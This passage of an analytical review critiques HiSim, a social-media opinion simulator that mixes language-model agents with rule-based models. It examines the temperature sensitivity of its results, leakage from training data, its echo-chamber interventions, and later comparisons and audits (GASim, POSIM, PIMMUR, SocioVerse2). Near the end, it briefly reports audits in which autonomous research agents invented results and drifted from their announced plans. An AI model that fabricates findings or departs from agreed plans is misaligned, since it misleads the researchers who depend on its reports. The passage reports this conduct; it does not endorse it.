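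The best evidence on how much the core users' exact words matter comes from the paper's test of temperature, which controls how random a language model's word choices are. The main experiments used a temperature of 0, which makes the output nearly fixed. At 1, the bounded confidence hybrid's correlation for #MeToo fell from 0.70 to 0.44, below the 0.48 of the rule alone. The other four hybrids' #MeToo correlations also fell, but the Lorenz hybrid's correlation for Roe v. Wade rose from 0.76 to 0.88. The hybrids beat the pure models in all 30 comparisons of shape at temperature 0, but in only 21 at temperature 1, winning on 14 of the 15 correlations and 7 of the 15 time-warping scores. Mou and colleagues say that temperature "can make a huge difference" and find the social judgement and Lorenz hybrids the most robust. I expect repeated runs at temperature 1 to vary as well, but the paper doesn't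 report that variation.

The experiment also relies too much on GPT-3.5, which writes the core users' tweets and labels the stance of both those tweets and the real ones. If it mislabels sarcastic opposition as support, the real public will look more supportive than it was, and the model's own supportive tweets will seem to match. Having people label a sample of real and simulated tweets, without knowing which were which, would show how much this affects the results.

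The risk that the model had read about the events in training differs between the movements. OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613*, the documentation page for the long-prompt variant of the GPT-3.5 version in HiSim, lists a knowledge cutoff of 1 September 2021. The #MeToo and Black Lives Matter events came before that date, and both Roe v. Wade events came after it, so the Roe v. Wade test is the least likely to be affected by memory of the events. Roe v. Wade also had the lowest accuracy on content type and on posting versus retweeting, and the smallest improvement of the best hybrid over the best pure model. With only three movements, this could easily be a coincidence. The rule-by-rule correlations for Roe v. Wade all improved, so memory of the events can't explain all the results.

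### The echo-chamber experiment

Mou and colleagues also used HiSim to study echo chambers, in which people mostly encounter content that resembles their own. They measured how similar each core user's tweets were to those of the accounts the user followed. The similarity rose over the run, staying between about 0.92 and 0.96 for #MeToo and between about 0.95 and 0.98 for Roe v. Wade. They take this as evidence that the simulation reproduces echo chambers.

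A simpler explanation is that one language model writes every tweet, and each agent's prompt contains tweets the model has just written, so the wording may converge whatever the agents' opinions are. Two opponents arguing about the Golden Globes could also write fairly similar texts. The researchers did not calculate the same measure for the real tweets, which would have shown whether real users converged too.

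They then tried three ways to break up the echo chambers in the #MeToo simulation. Homogeneity is the similarity measure just described, and the toxicity scores came from Perspective API, an online tool for rating comments.

| Intervention | Homogeneity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Show users opposing opinions | 0.855 | 0.143 |
| Show users neutral opinions | 0.858 | 0.130 |
| Encourage discussion under public hashtags | 0.896 | 0.116 |

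All three homogeneity scores are below the ordinary run's 0.92 to 0.96, which is the only available baseline. For the first two interventions, part of the drop may come from how similarity is measured. If the inserted tweets count as part of what a user reads, similarity falls even when the user writes the same things as before. The paper doesn't specify whether they count.

Mou and colleagues conclude that opposing opinions can increase toxicity and that public discussion can make exchanges more peaceful. But they give no toxicity score for a run without an intervention. The run with opposing opinions was the most toxic of the three, but all three could have been less toxic than the original, or all three more toxic. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a later simulation study, avoids this problem by including a control group whose feed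 is not modified.

A baseline would not fix the language model's politeness bias, which affects the toxicity results more directly than any others. A real #MeToo supporter whose feed suddenly fills with hostile tweets might respond with abuse, while GPT-3.5 would probably call the comments "disappointing".

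## How later researchers used and judged HiSim

Zhou and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China ran the most direct outside test of HiSim, using it as a baseline for their competing hybrid model, GASim, on three new datasets. They presented GASim at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They describe HiSim as the first framework to combine language-model agents with rule-based ones.

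### Three new controversies

Two of the datasets come from Twitter. One covers the 2017 argument over Russian interference in the US election ("Politics"), and the other covers the 2021 dispute over forced labour and cotton from Xinjiang ("Business"). The third comes from the Chinese platform Weibo and covers a 2024 row over alleged cheating in a mathematics contest ("Education"). Each dataset spans five to seven months, which Zhou and colleagues divided into 30 steps, so one step lasts five to seven days, compared with 12 hours in HiSim's own tests. The simulations have 10,000 agents, 100 of which run on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

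The table gives the correlation between the simulated and the real average attitude.

| Model | Politics | Business | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegselmann-Krause alone | 0.058 | 0.121 | 0.650 |
| Relative agreement alone | 0.269 | 0.452 | 0.201 |
| Lorenz alone | −0.064 | −0.123 | −0.322 |
| Language-model agents only | 0.128 | 0.068 | 0.401 |
| HiSim | −0.003 | −0.353 | 0.388 |
| GASim | 0.426 | 0.471 | 0.769 |

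Hegselmann-Krause, a formula from 2002, beats HiSim on all three datasets. Relative agreement beats it on Politics and Business, and even the Lorenz rule beats it on Business. In the 2024 tests, adding core users had raised the correlation in all 15 pairs.

HiSim did better on the average level of opinion. Its mean gap from the real curve was the second smallest after GASim's on Politics (0.107) and Education (0.248), but the largest on Business (0.230). This is almost the reverse of the 2024 results, where the shape was better and the level was often worse.

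### Why the comparison is hard to read

The two tests differ most in the share of core users, which fell from 30% to 1%. If all 100 core users in the new test switched from total opposition to total support, the population's average attitude would rise by only 0.02. In the original test, the same switch by all core users would have raised it by 0.6. Core users would also have had little indirect effect if ordinary users still heard one random agent per step, because each ordinary user would have heard a core user about 0.3 times in the whole run. HiSim's poor correlations are therefore consistent with the suspicion that its 2024 gains came largely from including the core users' own attitudes in the average.

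Zhou and colleagues instead blame HiSim's fixed set of opinion leaders, chosen by number of connections, for the "extreme and one-sided shifts" they report in its curve for Politics. But Mou and colleagues chose their core users by retweets and activity. It is also unclear how 1% of the population could cause such shifts, unless the ordinary users in this version listened mainly to the accounts they follow.

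Several other choices may have hurt HiSim. The GASim paper doesn't name the rule that drove HiSim's ordinary users. It may have been Lorenz, the default elsewhere in the paper, which had the lowest correlation on every dataset when the three rules were run alone. The original method requires calibrating HiSim on an earlier event, but the paper describes no such calibration. The language model ran at a temperature of 1, a setting that had lowered all five of HiSim's #MeToo correlations in 2024. The paper also reports no spread over repeated runs for any correlation, so chance could account for some of the differences.

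GASim had an advantage because Zhou and colleagues trained its component for ordinary users on real data from the first ten steps of the datasets, then scored the simulation over all 30. They argue that this avoids leakage because the 10,000 simulated agents have new profiles and a new network. However, the component was trained partly to match the real average attitude over those ten steps, which are a third of the curve used for scoring. Scoring only steps 11 to 30 would have been fairer, as would calibrating the older rules on the same ten steps.

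The test shows that HiSim doesn't transfer easily to a months-long controversy with very few core users and a different language model. It gives little evidence of how a calibrated HiSim with its usual 300 core users would perform.

### Run times and GASim's remedies

The timings are more useful because they depend less on tuning. HiSim's core users took 316 minutes and its ordinary users 84, about a fifth of the total. Mou and colleagues had expected ordinary users to add little until the population reached the millions. If updating time grows in proportion to the population, about 37,000 ordinary users would take as long as the 100 core users did, and about 110,000 would take as long as 300 core users working at the same speed. Zhou and colleagues estimate that simulating a million agents for 30 steps would take more than 100 hours.

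HiSim's slowness is mostly a software problem. HiSim updates ordinary users one after another, while GASim updates them all at once in 3 minutes. GASim's full run takes 40 minutes, a tenth as long as HiSim's. About 18 of those minutes are spent on neither the ordinary users nor the language-model agents, and the GASim paper attributes them to "minor I/O overheads".

GASim reduces token use for core users by scoring their memories without a language model (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). HiSim uses a language model to rate how important and urgent each memory is, while GASim links similar memories in a network and spreads relevance scores along the links. Zhou and colleagues report that this cut token use from 316,944 to 61,771. These totals probably describe a single step rather than a full run, since 316,944 tokens over 100 users and 30 steps would leave about 106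 per turn, too few for a HiSim prompt.

GASim also picks new core users at every step, choosing the 100 agents whose network neighbours hold the most varied opinions. It measures variety by entropy:

$$e_i = -\sum_j p_{ij} \log_2 p_{ij},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of agent $i$'s neighbours who hold opinion $j$. An agent whose neighbours all agree scores 0, and one whose neighbours split evenly among four opinions scores 2. This is a strange definition of an opinion leader, because it measures the variety of views around a person and not how many people listen. Zhou and colleagues answer that 94% of the chosen agents were in the top fifth by number of followers. That may be partly automatic, since a larger neighbourhood has room for more opinions.

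For ordinary users, GASim replaces the formula with a small neural network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. This change mattered most. On Politics, going back to HiSim's style of memory lowered GASim's correlation from 0.43 to 0.29, and fixing the core users by follower count lowered it to 0.25. Replacing the neural network with the Lorenz rule lowered it to −0.10. Ordinary users make up 99% of the agents, so the method used to update them largely determines the result. The neural network is also the component that was trained on the real data, so the experiment can't distinguish the benefit of a better method from the benefit of that training.

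### Volume of attention, and another use for core users

*POSIM* makes a different criticism, that HiSim "could not reproduce multi-phase hotness evolution". Hotness is the amount of attention an event attracts, which may surge, fade and surge again when new facts emerge. The criticism is correct because, by design, HiSim's ordinary users never post and its core users each get one turn every 12 hours, so the simulated volume of posts can't rise or fall much. But Mou and colleagues set out to forecast attitudes, which can stay the same even when attention rises sharply.

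POSIM addresses this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each post temporarily raises the chance of further posts. A burst of posts can then prompt more posts before dying out, and a later news item can start another burst. Someone forecasting protests would want to track this activity as well as HiSim's attitude curve, since a movement with steady support and a surge of posts probably differs from one with equally steady support but no posts.

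In its comparison table, POSIM credits HiSim with matching real statistics, but not with testing individual behaviour, reproducing group phenomena or trying interventions on real events. This is a little harsh, because Mou and colleagues compared simulated core users with real people one by one and tried three interventions on the #MeToo simulation, although neither exercise was strong.

In *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) divide users in the same way for a different task, predicting who will interact with a new post. A language model predicts which of a small set of core users would engage with it. A neural network trained on past sharing then starts from those users and ranks everyone else. On data from three Chinese platforms, this cut the cost of running the language model by 83% to 99.9% compared with simulating every user,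 and gave better predictions.

Li and colleagues justify using a language model for only some users more by how much data there is on each user than by how influential the user is. A language model can imitate someone with a long history of posts, but it tends to guess badly about someone who rarely posts. This is a better reason than HiSim's for simulating the majority who rarely post with a simpler method. It also suggests choosing core users by how much is known about them, which HiSim did only in part when it picked the most frequent tweeters.

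Their test also addresses a gap in HiSim's, which never checked ordinary users separately. They compare the ranking of the whole population with the people who actually interacted with the post, so errors on ordinary users count. Their task is easier to score, though, because shares are recorded, unlike most changes of attitude.

### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) applies a more general standard in a preregistered audit of 576 studies, from 350 papers, that simulate social behaviour with language models. PIMMUR stands for six requirements: profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. The auditors found that 91.1% of the studies broke at least one requirement and 14 studies met all six. They had derived the requirements from an earlier review of 39 papers, including HiSim's, and found that 35 of those papers broke at least one.

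The table shows the pass rates for the audit's 57 studies of opinion dynamics and how HiSim's design does under the same coding rules. The true pass rates are probably lower, because the auditors left out studies that didn't report enough to judge.

| Requirement | Studies that pass | HiSim's design |
|---|---|---|
| Profile: agents differ from one another | 75% | Passes, with profiles based on real accounts |
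| Interaction: agents respond to what others do | 100% | Passes, since core users read each other's tweets |
| Memory: agents retain past events | 90% | Passes |
| Minimal control: prompts don't dictate the result | 53% | Doubtful |
| Unawareness: the model can't tell what the study is about | 31% | Probably fails |
| Realism: researchers compare results with human data | 38% | Passes, using real tweets |

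HiSim's pass on realism puts it ahead of most similar work. The auditors cite Larooij and Törnberg's 2025 critical review of such simulations on this point, and they object to studies that check a language model only against another idealised model. But a simulation passes this rule if researchers compared it with human data, regardless of how well it did. HiSim passes even though always guessing the most common answer was more accurate on every individual test.

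One of the audit's experiments shows why minimal control matters. An earlier study of fake news had told GPT-3.5 agents to show confirmation bias, then reported that false beliefs spread. When the auditors deleted that instruction, the share of agents who ended up believing the news fell from 56% to 33%. HiSim's printed prompt contains no instruction that direct, and the audit permits personas. But the profile of an "amplifier" describes someone who likes to be first to retweet, and the individual test then scores whether the agent retweets, so some of that score probably measures how closely the agent follows its profile.

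GASim looks worse by the same standard, because its prompt tells core agents to speak "with personal biases" and to change their minds only when the evidence convinces them. But the boundary is hard to draw. The auditors left this judgement to six language models, and the share of all the studies that passed ranged from 28% to 73% depending on the model. The models' verdicts matched those of human judges only moderately well.

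The more serious problem for HiSim is the unawareness requirement, that agents should not recognise the experiment they are in. The auditors worry that a model will recognise a famous experiment and reproduce the textbook result. A HiSim agent could similarly reproduce historical events, since its prompt names #MeToo and gives the date. A stronger model would write more convincing tweets, but it would probably also contain more information about what happened next. In the audit, newer models identified the purpose of a study in 65% of cases, compared with 51% for older models in the first review, although the two figures come from different sets of studies.

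The auditors suggest using models trained only on old texts, which contain nothing about later experiments. HiSim's users can more simply choose an event that took place after the model's training data ends. The Roe v. Wade test already met this condition, though largely by accident.

### What HiSim's own group did next

Wei's group returned to HiSim in 2026 as one of seven case studies for SocioVerse2, a platform for running social simulations. All three of HiSim's authors are among the 22 people who wrote the report. Zhang and colleagues say they rebuilt HiSim from scratch on the new platform. But the results they print are identical to the last digit to those from 2024, and they credit the plotted curves to the original runs, so the case study is not a replication.

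They read the old results generously. They conclude that core users "reproduce the positions of their real counterparts", citing stance accuracies of 0.90 to 0.97. They mention that the F1 scores are much lower but don't explain that nearly all the real tweets were supportive. They also repeat the original claim that simulating ordinary users takes little compute, two months after Zhou and colleagues published timings that point to a much lower limit.

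Zhang and colleagues highlight the Lorenz hybrid, which had the smallest error in average attitude for all three movements (0.0035, 0.0093 and 0.0023) and a correlation of at least 0.5 for each. Someone who had to pick one rule in advance might reasonably choose it. But the results in GASim suggest that it isn't a safe default, since the Lorenz rule on its own did badly on all three datasets there.

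The new platform could fix some of HiSim's weaknesses. It can copy a simulation partway through, change one thing in the copy and let both versions continue. This would supply the control run missing from the echo-chamber experiment. The platform also supplies background information as it stood on a given date, which would guard against news arriving before the event it reports.

The group's other case studies meet a higher standard than HiSim's. In a simulation of racial segregation in Chicago, Zhang and colleagues compared the language model with five rule-based models that worked under the same limits on moving house. They repeated the main run from five starting points and reported confidence intervals. They also removed all mention of race from the prompts, and the trend toward segregation reversed. The HiSim study lacks the equivalent test, which would be a run without news items.

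Zhang and colleagues think human researchers should be in charge of such simulations. They cite audits in which autonomous research agents invented results and drifted from their announced plans. Their platform therefore lets researchers inspect and edit each stage of a study, and logs every intervention so that others can trace a conclusion back to its inputs. Its population service supplies only demographic tags and statistical profiles, never raw posts or identifying details. That is much stricter than HiSim, which models each core user on a real person's account. The rebuilt case study still describes core users that way.

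These safeguards protect personal data and protect a study from careless software, but they don't determine what a researcher or a government may use the forecasts for. POSIM's developers say they built their simulator to test ways of guiding public opinion, and government accounts are one of its four types of agent. In their experiments, empathetic messages meant to calm people sometimes deepened negative feeling. A government could use such a result to avoid making a crisis worse, or to find the most effective message for quieting a protest.
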